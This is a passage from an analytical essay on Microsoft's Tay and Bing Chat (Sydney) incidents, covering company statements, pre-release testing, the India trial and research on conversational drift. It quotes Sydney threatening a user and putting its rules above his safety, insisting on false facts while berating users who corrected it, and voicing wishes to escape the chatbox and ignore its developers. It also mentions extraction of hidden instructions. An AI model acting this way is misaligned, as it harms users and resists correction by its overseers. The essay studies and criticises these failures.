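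A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on Tay having been learning software in the relevant sense. If flyingpenguin is right, learning had little to do with Tay's behavior. The two criticisms are hard to combine as explanations, but both imply that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse. The company should have expected some strangers to teach Tay abuse if it was learning from them, and it needed no theory of learning software to foresee what people on Twitter would make Tay say if it was simply repeating things on command.

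### The tone of February 2023

Microsoft used much milder language about Bing Chat. In *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week, the company wrote that in long sessions the chatbot could be "prompted/provoked" into replies that were not necessarily helpful or in its intended tone. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot prompts it, but "provoked" implies that the user did something to deserve the answer.

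Microsoft offered two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to match users' tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. About one in ten therefore had 15 or more, and Microsoft had said that trouble could begin at 15 questions. The two figures may not be comparable, since "messages" might include the chatbot's replies.

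In the same review, Microsoft thanked people who were "really testing the capabilities and limits of the service" and mentioned a few two-hour chats, adding an exclamation mark. It also welcomed the chatbot's use for social entertainment, which it had not fully planned for, as an example of a new technology finding its market. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said that nobody had expected people to spend hours trying to derail the chatbot. He made the long conversations sound like a misuse of the product, while Microsoft treated them in the review as useful work by volunteers.

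| | Lee on Tay, 25 March 2016 | Microsoft on Bing Chat, 15 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What users did | Carried out a "coordinated attack" | "Prompted/provoked" the chatbot |
| What the chatbot wrote | "Wildly inappropriate and reprehensible" words | Replies outside the "designed tone" |
| Message to those who tested its limits | Blame | Thanks |
| Apology | "Deeply sorry" | None |
| Responsibility | "Full responsibility" for lack of foresight | Not mentioned |
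| Next step | Keep Tay offline until Microsoft could better anticipate malice | Possibly a tool for starting afresh, and finer control for users |

The difference partly reflects the harm each chatbot did. Tay insulted whole groups of people in public, including many who had never heard of it, while Bing Chat mostly insulted the person using it, in private, who could close the window. Microsoft also published its review the day before Roose's article appeared, so it had not yet faced the worst publicity.

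The company's other defence was that Bing Chat was only a preview. Its spokespeople stressed this to reporters, and told Fast Company that the hostile replies were part of the learning process. People on a waiting list for a preview do expect faults, but Microsoft could have made the same excuse for Tay, which it had presented as an experiment from the start, and Lee apologised anyway. By the time of the review, users had also published threats that Bing Chat had made against them by name, and calling these a problem of tone considerably understated them.

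### Three conversations that test the explanation

The quarrel over what year it was began when a user asked about the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released in December 2022. According to Fortune, Bing Chat said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. It then told the user, "You are wasting my time and yours." It ended by suggesting, among other things, that the user admit the mistake and apologise.

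This is the clearest case of an ordinary user. The person wanted to know about a film, and the only provocation was correctly telling Bing the date. Because the evidence came from a user's screenshots, Fortune wrote that Bing had "allegedly" sent the messages. But a named witness, Fast Company technology editor Harry McCracken, had a similar experience when he got into an argument with Bing Chat about the history of his own high school. It refused to admit a mistake and told him he was making himself look "foolish and stubborn".

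Microsoft's point about tone does not explain much here. A user who corrects an error may sound firm, and perhaps the chatbot's replies became firmer in return. But Microsoft launched Bing Chat knowing it would make mistakes, and people correct a search assistant when it is wrong. If a correction is enough to provoke the chatbot, users will provoke it during normal use.

Marvin von Hagen's case is less clear, because he had deliberately tested Bing Chat's limits and published its rules. But he did not trick it in his message of 14 February, which Boing Boing (2023) reproduces. He gave his name, asked what Bing knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was, and then asked whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him.

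Besides calling him a potential threat, Bing Chat accused him of hacking it. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, and it promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first". It threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried again, then thanked him for using Bing Chat and added a smiling emoji. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes a slightly different reply, which called him a threat to the chatbot's "security and privacy". He had probably received more than one such reply, which would mean the threat was not an isolated accident.

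Many people would ask a search engine what it knows about them, but far fewer would ask it to choose between its rules and their safety. That part of von Hagen's question was plainly loaded, since it invited the chatbot to see him as an opponent. But asking a loaded question doesn't bypass a safeguard, and the chatbot could have answered that not harming him came first. The long-session explanation doesn't apply, since the threat came in reply to a single message. Von Hagen's earlier probing did affect the answer, but only because Microsoft had connected the model to a search engine that could find his tweets about it.

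Provocation explains more of Roose's conversation with Bing Chat, whose replies became strange after he asked about its "shadow self". Another report in Fortune (2023) quotes some of the wishes that followed, such as "I want to ignore the Bing team" and "I want to escape the chatbox". Roose had asked for something like this, and a program that continues text in a suitable style will write dark wishes when asked to describe its dark side, just as it will write a poem when asked for one.

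Roose had not asked Sydney to fall in love with him, and he could not stop its declarations of love by changing the subject. Microsoft could reply that an hour of questions about secret desires had led to them, and that may well be true. But in that case Roose caused them without meaning to, and a lonely user might have the same conversation with no intention of testing anything. It makes less sense to blame Roose for the declarations of love, which made the conversation famous, than for any other part of it.

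### What Microsoft tested before it released Bing Chat

Microsoft published its fullest account of its testing two months later in *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April. Much of the testing was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Microsoft and OpenAI began this work together in the summer of 2022 with tests of the raw model. Their stated aim was to produce harmful responses, find ways to misuse the model and learn what it could and could not do.

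A team from several disciplines then ran "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing's new features before the preview opened. This time they tested the whole product, including its safeguards, to learn how hostile users might exploit it. Microsoft also used testers who looked for weaknesses without acting as attackers.

In 2022 Microsoft told its testers to look for problems, a substantial change from the tests on Tay, which Lee had described in terms of making conversations a positive experience. Users of the new Bing also had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which the company said would discourage abuse. Their chats were private, so trolls could no longer make the chatbot post directly to the public, although they could still publish screenshots.

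Microsoft also built a system to measure how often harmful replies occurred. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a second program used them to simulate a user. GPT-4 then scored the conversations using the method Bird described. Microsoft could therefore repeat the measurement each time it changed the product, but such a system can only count the kinds of harm that someone has thought to include.

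The document's examples of problematic content are self-harm and violence, graphic content, intellectual property, inaccurate information, hate speech and illegal activities. In the quarrel about *Avatar*, the chatbot's mistake about the year counts as inaccurate information, but none of these categories covers scolding the user for giving the right year. Nor do they cover a chatbot declaring its love and refusing to change the subject. Microsoft may have tested for such behaviour under another name, but it did not mention doing so.

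Microsoft was more direct about long conversations. It wrote that it had learned "during the preview period" that very long sessions could lead to repetitive or unhelpful replies or an unintended tone, so it had limited the number of turns. The testers had therefore either not held such conversations or not recognised the problem. Users in an earlier trial in India had already complained about hostile replies, which makes the oversight harder to excuse.

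Microsoft also did not disclose how many people tested Bing Chat, how long their conversations lasted, what they found or which findings delayed or changed the release. It is unclear how much of the measurement system existed on 7 February, because the company described an "updated" version of it in April. The evidence shows that Microsoft took attackers far more seriously than it had in 2016. But the non-adversarial testers were best placed to discover that Bing Chat would argue with a user about a film, and Microsoft published nothing about what they saw.

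### Microsoft's reply about Copilot in 2024

A year later Microsoft was blaming users again. By then it had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot and was building it into Windows, Office and its security software. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes several disturbing exchanges that users had posted online. One person, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, then used emojis three more times and said it did not care whether the user lived or died.

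In another exchange, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, but later in the same reply it suggested that this might be wrong and that he might not deserve happiness. It finished with a devil emoji.

Microsoft investigated and said that users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot. A spokesperson said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and that people would not experience it "when using the service as intended". Quartz reported that Microsoft had also told Gizmodo that Fraser had tried to manipulate the chatbot. Fraser denied it and told Davalos and Bass that he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky".

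Researchers have shown that such tricks work on many chatbots. A user can, for example, disguise a forbidden request as something harmless. The message about emojis may well have been a test of this general kind, since its sender described a very unusual reaction and did not respond to the reporters. Even so, the request to leave out emojis was itself harmless, and Copilot could have complied without breaking any rule.

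Fraser was probably testing Copilot too, given his profession and his decision to publish the result. But people in real distress ask chatbots the same question, and that is not misuse. Microsoft's assurance about intended use would be true only if none of them ever received a similar answer, and the company offered no evidence of that.

Microsoft's 2024 reply resembles its March 2016 statement about users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", except that it no longer claimed the users had worked together. Microsoft apologized a day after the 2016 statement, but the 2024 reply, from a spokesperson, contained neither an apology nor any acceptance of responsibility. The company had also stopped thanking people for exploring the chatbot's limits. It said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block "these types of prompts". Blocking them would prevent more screenshots of such exchanges,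 but it would help a suicidal user only if Copilot then gave a better answer.

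## Learning from interaction: three meanings of the phrase

Microsoft used the word "learning" to explain the bad replies of both chatbots, but the word covers three different processes:

- learning from users, in which what people type changes the stored system, so that it later answers other people differently
- adaptation within a conversation, in which the earlier text changes the next reply while the stored system stays the same
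- learning by the company, whose staff watch what happens in public and then change the product

If a chatbot learns from users, a few hostile people can make its replies worse for everyone. If it only adapts within a conversation, a bad reply reaches only the person in that conversation, who may have meant no harm. A company can learn from a bad reply only after somebody has received it.

### One hostile sentence and two users

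Suppose Ann gets a chatbot to repeat the sentence "Cyclists are vermin". An hour later, Ben, who has never heard of Ann, opens the same chatbot and asks whether he should cycle to work.

If the chatbot is Tay, Ben may see the sentence before he types anything, because Tay posted in public. A program that repeats things on command can do this without learning. Whether Ann also affects Tay's reply to Ben depends on how Microsoft built Tay. If Tay used Ann's messages only to tailor its replies to her, Ben gets a normal answer. If Tay added her sentence to material it drew on for all users, or used it to adjust a model that served everyone, it might tell Ben that cyclists are vermin. People who say that Twitter taught Tay to be racist usually mean this last possibility.

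In Bing Chat, Ann's sentence stays in her own conversation, where it can affect the next ten replies she gets. Ben's conversation starts without it, using the same model and hidden instructions as Ann's.

| Route from Ann to Ben | Tay | Bing Chat in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben sees the sentence in public | Yes, on Twitter | Only if Ann publishes it |
| The stored system changes | Possible, but Microsoft never disclosed how Tay worked | Not until the developers update the model |
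| Ann's conversation carries over into Ben's | Unknown | No |
| A web search brings the sentence back | No known search function | Possible, if Ann publishes it and the search finds it |
| Staff change the product | Yes | Yes |

The separation between conversations protected Bing Chat's users from what many people believe happened to Tay. Large language models have this separation by default, so it need not reflect a lesson from 2016. Developers train the model before release, and it doesn't change while people talk to it. Microsoft would have had to do extra work to make Bing Chat learn continuously from its users.

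### How much Tay learned from its users

Microsoft documented that Tay recorded conversations and used them to personalise its replies. The stronger claim, that abusive users changed how Tay answered everyone else, is inferred mostly from advertising.

Journalists usually quoted only half of the slogan on Tay's website. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* includes the rest, which says that the more you chat, the smarter Tay gets, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Read literally, that is a promise to remember each user, which would not carry what one user said into conversations with another. "Smarter" suggests more general learning, but the slogan is weak evidence of how Tay worked.

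Microsoft's statements don't settle the matter. The company's first comment to the press mentioned learning, but the "commenting skills" it accused users of abusing could just as well mean a repeat function. Peter Lee, the head of research, came closest to a general explanation when he wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" at the end of his apology, reprinted in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*. That is true both of a system that changes permanently and of one that only responds to its current input.

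Other writers stated the inference as fact. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written a year after the release, says that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating offensive posts of its own. That sequence, if it happened, would look like learning, but users might also have tried dictation first and questions later. By February 2023 the claim had become background knowledge, and O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*, mentioned in passing that users had "trained" Tay to make racist and sexist remarks.

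A simple experiment could have settled the question. Someone could have opened a new account early on 23 March, asked Tay a few neutral questions, and asked the same questions from another new account that night. If the answers had become abusive, that would probably have meant the shared system had changed. Nobody appears to have done this in the 16 hours available, and Microsoft soon deleted most of the offensive tweets.

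### Search results as a memory

Bing Chat's conversations were separate from one another, but the chatbot could use information from the web in any of them. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published the day after the launch, called the new chatbot "dramatically more aware" of the current web than ChatGPT and considered this the biggest difference between them. When a question needed current information, the software ran a search and gave the model text from the results. Microsoft called this text "grounding data" because it was meant to keep the answers based on real sources.

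Web search also let past conversations affect new ones. If a user published a conversation and journalists wrote about it, Bing could find the articles and give the model a description of its own earlier behaviour the next time the subject came up. News that Marvin von Hagen had published the chatbot's rules reached it this way.

*Bing Unbound* describes another case, in which a Reddit user asked Bing Chat to read an article on how to trick it into revealing its hidden instructions. The chatbot answered that it used a different architecture and was "immune to such attacks". This was false, since users had already extracted the instructions. The chatbot denied the article's accurate information about it, much as it denied its errors when the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien asked about them.

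This kind of memory was patchy. It was limited to what people had published and the search could find, and it lasted only until the conversation ended. Ben would almost certainly never see Ann's sentence, because a search about cycling to work would be very unlikely to return her screenshot. More press coverage of Sydney gave Bing Chat more to find, and the people named in that coverage were the most exposed, because a question about them would bring up the story.

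In its review of the first week, Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions that need exact figures, such as those in financial reports. This was a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but search also brought back a problem Satya Nadella had described after Tay, when he warned of people polluting the text an AI system learns from. An attacker could write a web page for Bing Chat to read, even without being able to change its stored model.

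### Confusion and mirroring

Search explains how some conversations affected later ones, but not why single conversations went wrong as they grew longer. Microsoft attributed those failures to the model mirroring users' tone and, in very long sessions, losing track of which question it was answering.

Later research supports the point about confusion but also corrects it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), some of them at Microsoft, split each of 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming and elementary maths into pieces. A second model then played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn to the model being tested. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and may not mention the melting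 until much later.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models scored 95 per cent as well as on the original instruction, so the rewording did not explain the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

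This resembles the argument about the *Avatar* film, in which Bing Chat wrote that the year was 2022 and kept defending the claim. But Laban and colleagues found the drop in conversations of only two turns, so a model can get stuck even when a session isn't "very long". They also measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were polite.

Mirroring is plausible because a language model continues the text it is given. An AI Incident Database discussion of Roose's conversation compares it to improvisational theatre, where actors accept a partner's premise and build on it. If a user writes like an interrogator, the model may respond as though it is being interrogated.

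In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured something similar between pairs of models. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then used these to calculate how far apart two replies were. When a model debated itself, its replies settled into a region specific to that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had debated itself.

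Results varied widely around the average. One pair of OpenAI models ended up 68 per cent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. Claude Haiku shifted least towards its partners, and they tended to pick up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Models do pick up each other's style, but they also have their own tendencies, and some barely change.

Both speakers in these debates were programs, so the result applies only loosely to human users. Still, it helps address a weakness in Microsoft's explanation that Sydney mirrored the user's tone. Mirroring might account for a hostile reply to a hostile user, but Roose had declared love only for his spouse, so Sydney's declarations of love must have come from something other than his tone.

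### Scott's account and a small probability table

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Roose a different explanation. The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), a reprint of Roose's column, quotes him as saying that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. He also said that the more a user tries to tease a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further the model gets from reality.

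A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then picks one. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) quotes the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who explains that always picking the most probable word makes the text flat and sometimes repetitive, so developers let the program occasionally pick lower-ranked words at random. In a normal conversation, one word is usually much more probable than the rest, so this randomness does little harm. But in a very strange conversation, many words might be almost equally probable. The choice would then be nearly random, and each odd word would make the conversation stranger.

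The numbers below are invented. They give the probability of four possible words after "I want to".

| Next word | Ordinary search question | Near-equal probabilities | After a declaration of love |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| love | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| argue | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| evaporate | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Suppose that the program faces this choice ten times and, for simplicity, that the choices don't affect one another. The chance of getting "love" at least eight times is about 1 in 1,800 with near-equal probabilities, and about 82 per cent with the probabilities in the last column. With near-equal probabilities, the chatbot would typically switch between offering help, picking a fight, declaring its love and saying that it wants to evaporate.

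Roose's transcript looks like the last column. Sydney kept returning to the same subject, in grammatical sentences and with a consistent attitude to Roose and his marriage. If the model had been choosing at random among unrelated words, its replies would have become incoherent within a sentence or two.

Part of the account is correct. Real choices do affect one another, because each word the program picks becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next probabilities. A single unlikely "love" could move the conversation from the middle column to the last one. Chance may therefore explain why Roose got a declaration of love where another user might have got a quarrel, but not why the declarations continued. Near-equal probabilities needn't produce nonsense either, as long as the likely words all suit the same character, as "love", "adore" and "cherish" do.

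Two days after Microsoft introduced its limits, Schmidt (2023) explained the persistence better in *You've never talked to a language model*. In his view, the model writes a character in a dialogue by predicting what that character would do next. Someone who has confessed a secret love would not cheerfully drop the subject, so the character "has to commit to the infatuation". On this account, Sydney kept going because the model was predicting text properly, even though the product was failing as a search assistant.

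Laban and colleagues repeated some of their tests with the randomness turned down, so that the model chose the likeliest word almost every time. This greatly narrowed the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task when it received complete instructions in one message. It helped little or not at all in the split conversations, where a gap of around 30 points remained even with the simulated user on the same setting. Small differences early in a conversation apparently grew into large ones later.

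In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour persists from one turn to the next when the model always picks the most likely word. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and question set, and recorded whether each answer contained a factual error, a refusal, or sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user. They then added the probability that a model repeats a behaviour it has just shown to the probability that it continues not to show a behaviour that was absent from its last answer. The sum would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference. For refusals in one set of questions it was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, and the average across all the sets was 1.31.

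These figures may overstate the effect of history, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and two similar questions may both draw refusals regardless of what came before. They checked this on one model by comparing answers to the same question after different preceding answers. The effect was smaller but remained, and the percentages they report add up to between 1.03 and 1.20. When they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared.

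Persistence was modest in these tests, and it occurred even without randomness. Simhi and colleagues studied refusals and errors rather than romance, so their numbers can't be applied directly to Sydney. Their result on changes of topic also fits poorly with Roose's experience, since asking about a rake interrupted Sydney only briefly. A single change of subject may not be enough after an hour of intimate talk.

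### How a chatbot slips out of its role

Persistence explains why Sydney continued, but the model first had to stop behaving like a search assistant. One common explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, because it makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on this idea, including a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A fading prompt could explain why the assistant's manner weakened, but not why Sydney's manner replaced it.

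The subject of the conversation seems to matter as well as its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined activity inside three openly available models. They had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and compared its internal activity in these roles with its normal activity. This gave them a scale running from the default assistant to characters very unlike it. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other models acting as users.

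In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They moved well away from it when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on itself, such as one that accused it of "still hedging", had this effect. Roose spent an hour asking similar questions about a shadow self and hidden rules.

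Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. They concluded that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This supports Microsoft's suspicion that users' messages shape the reply, and counts against the idea that a model's replies get worse simply because a conversation has reached a certain number of turns. But each message depends on what came before it, so the influence of the latest message is hard to separate from that of the earlier conversation.

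The rake question is again a useful test. A practical question should return the model to the assistant role, and this one did for the first part of the reply, but the earlier conversation determined the rest.

However, practical work doesn't guarantee stability. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Tests of when drift began ran for up to 1,500 steps, far beyond the 15 turns Lu and colleagues used. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

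In the same tests, condensing the earlier part of a session did not reliably undo drift, but a single reminder of the intended role largely did. Lu and colleagues also intervened more directly, by limiting how far the model's internal activity could move from the assistant end of their scale. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's persona, with no loss on tests of ability. In February 2023 Microsoft used a blunter remedy, making people start a new conversation after a few turns.

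None of these experiments used the model behind Bing Chat, and Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt. Together, they still favour an explanation in which the user's questions draw the model out of its assigned role, the prompt's influence becomes too weak to hold it there, and the model's earlier replies keep it in the new role. Microsoft had identified the influence of the user's tone within a week, but its explanation left out the influence of the chatbot's own replies.

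### The case for learning in public

Microsoft learned about Sydney's drift from the people who experienced it, and its leaders argued that there was no other way to find out. Lee had made a similar argument in his apology for Tay. He wrote that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that developers have to iterate with many people, "often in public forums".

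Nadella repeated the idea at the launch of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. O'Brien reported him saying that AI had to develop with human preferences and social norms, and that "you're not going to do that in a lab". A week later, the Bing team wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Scott told Roose that things like their conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

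These claims differ in strength. Lee was writing after a failure, and he added the condition that Microsoft learn step by step and "without offending people in the process". Nadella cited the limits of the laboratory as a reason to release a product that had not yet failed. The Bing team also promised to maintain safety and trust, and its "solely" leaves plenty of room for private testing first, while Scott's "impossible" leaves no room for it.

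Scott's version is wrong about the conversation that prompted it. He explained that the vast majority of conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused, but Microsoft could have tested differently. Roose needed only a keyboard and an evening, and Microsoft could have asked its own testers to spend two hours questioning the chatbot about its feelings.

The weaker version is much easier to defend. A company can't hire testers with every language, mood and reason for using a search engine, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations may never come up in a trial with a few hundred people. Some faults also depend on publicity. Before the release, there were no news stories about Sydney for Bing Chat to find and dispute. Testers could have planted imitation articles, but only if someone had thought to test for this.

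Public use did lead to changes. Microsoft made small improvements every day, added a counter showing how many turns a conversation had left, and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had revised the guidelines for its human reviewers in December 2022, after collecting feedback on ChatGPT. The reviewers' judgements then helped to adjust the model.

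In that process, what the company learns eventually changes the stored system, so users do influence later versions. Microsoft acknowledged this at the launch, when it described public feedback as required "to improve our models". Unlike in the popular account of Tay, employees and reviewers screen users' messages before they can change the model. Ann's sentence about cyclists could reach Ben months later only if the people screening it failed to reject it. This is a safeguard against a coordinated attack, although OpenAI had its own reasons, apart from Tay, to work this way.

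A serious objection is that Microsoft learns from these exchanges and gets a better product, while the person who received the threat is left upset, or worse. O'Brien knew that Bing Chat could not think or feel, yet he told the American public radio network NPR that knowing the basics doesn't stop you from becoming "deeply unsettled". Someone who knew less, or who was already in distress, might have taken the same messages much harder. The people Tay insulted had not signed up for anything, and although Bing Chat's users had joined a waiting list to try a search engine, they had not thereby agreed to be compared to Hitler.

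Microsoft's best reply is that waiting also has risks. If a fault appears only in public use, a longer private trial postpones it, perhaps until the product has far more users. A limited preview exposes fewer people to the fault and lets the company fix what they find. Microsoft (2023) made this argument in May, when it called real-world testing "critical" to its ability to open the new Bing to more people. Most of the known harm was also fairly minor, and the company acted within days.

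This is a good reply for rare faults and for those that depend on publicity, but not for faults that appear in long, personal conversations. A few dozen paid testers could have had those conversations before the launch, knowing what they had agreed to and with someone from Microsoft in the room.

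## Foreseeability: the warnings before Bing Chat was released

Microsoft did have testers outside the laboratory before February 2023. It had been trying out a chatbot called Sydney in India, and at least two people had complained about it on the company's own support forum. Critics took this as proof that Microsoft should have foreseen what happened, but they often ran together three different claims:

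- Something would go wrong once the public could use Bing Chat.
- The chatbot would turn hostile or emotional towards the people using it.
- Microsoft already had reports of the chatbot doing this.

A company that expects trouble but doesn't know what kind can only watch closely and react quickly. If it expects its chatbot to insult people, it can test for insults. If it already has a report of an insult, it can try to reproduce the conversation and delay the release until it finds the cause.

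### What Microsoft expected

Hardly anyone disputes that some failure was likely. Around the time of the launch, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the testing had been very thorough but that he still expected some problem nobody had foreseen. Semafor also noted that stories about rogue chatbots had become familiar in the industry, and that Meta had recently withdrawn a program trained on scientific papers after it produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

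Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the technology's potential harms before the release, and that "much of this work was without precedent". This is a reasonable defence against accusations of carelessness, and the company's red teaming supports it. But because much of the work was new, the people doing it had little basis for confidence that they had covered everything.

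Jordi Ribas, who ran the search and AI side of Bing, told the Associated Press in launch week that Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's technology more than a year earlier but had held it back, judging it too inaccurate for search. He said it was still not good enough in November 2022 because it made up wrong answers.

Ribas's account suggests that Microsoft was willing to wait for a product it considered unready, but he was measuring readiness by accuracy. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes can still be abusive when someone points one out, as Bing Chat was in the quarrel about the *Avatar* film.

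### The trial in India

Microsoft did not mention its earlier trials when it launched Bing Chat. Two weeks later, Caitlin Roulston, its director of communications, said the name Sydney came from an older chat feature, built on "earlier models", that the company began testing in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), citing The Verge, reports that public tests inside Bing began in 2021 in a small number of countries.

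The complaint that became famous was posted on 23 November 2022, when a user in India calling themselves Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving" and pasted in what the chatbot had written. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that this was useless, that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user "delusional or paranoid".

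Sydney also rejected feedback altogether. *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes its statement from the thread, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" and had become preoccupied with an imaginary battle between its creator and the robot.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it as the argument went on. Some of Sydney's hostility may therefore have mirrored Gupta's, an explanation Microsoft later gave for the conversations of February 2023. The complaint was still useful, because people do swear at software that insults them, and a developer who studied this conversation in November could have learned about the mirroring then.

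A second exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, is closer to ordinary use. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, describes an argument over who owned Twitter. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still the chief executive. When the user correctly answered that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation. The *Avatar* quarrel two months later was almost the same failure, in which the chatbot defended an out-of-date fact and blamed the person who corrected it.

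Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could confirm that the pasted replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's conversation when Mollman asked. The date of Gupta's post is good evidence that they were. Gupta posted in November, 11 weeks before Bing Chat's launch and, as Willison observes, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a hoaxer could not have copied a style that became public only in February. Microsoft later took the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

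The published extracts from the thread show only some of the behavior that users saw in February. They include the chatbot's insults and its refusal to accept correction, but no declaration of love or threat to ruin a named person.

### Marcus's timeline and who read the complaint

On 20 February 2023, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the thread. He thought Microsoft had tried the chatbot in Indonesia as well as India. The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus built an argument around the thread in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*.

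Marcus set out a timeline that began with Tay. After 2016, he wrote, the industry learned not to release products too soon and to be careful with those that can learn from the open web. In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard. On 2 February 2023 Smith presented Microsoft as the company that takes responsibility for AI seriously, and within two weeks the internet was full of reports about Sydney. Marcus saved the entry for November 2022, the forum thread, for last. He then asked, incredulously, whether "The Responsible AI Company" had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and pressed on anyway.

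The timeline shows that Microsoft had the information on a website it ran, but not that anyone responsible for Bing Chat had read it. Semafor reports that the customer service representative who answered Gupta was unsure what the post meant and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" The representative had apparently never heard of Sydney, and so would not have known which team to alert.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, tweeted that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints, which implies that the team had looked for complaints. Either it did not search the forum, or its search did not find a thread whose title spelled the name "Sidney".

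Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Both could be true. A company can be ignorant because it neglected to read complaints, and one part of a large company can have information that another part needs but lacks. Semafor was more forgiving about the forum, arguing that executives could be excused for missing a few posts there, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them.

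Even a few forum posts can indicate many more hostile conversations, because most people affected may not post. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in the trial held a million conversations, that one in 10,000 turned hostile, and that one in 100 of the people affected posted about it on the forum. Microsoft would then have had 100 hostile conversations and one complaint. A lack of complaints on a forum is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot behaves well, and one detailed complaint is a good reason to search the stored conversations for others like it.

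The thread also weakens the argument that Microsoft's executives made for learning in public. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, telling Axios that you can't perfect a product in a lab and have to "get it out and test it with people". Microsoft had already done that with an earlier version, and one user had reported the problem in writing, but public testing helps only if such reports reach someone who can change the product.

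### Which model Microsoft was testing

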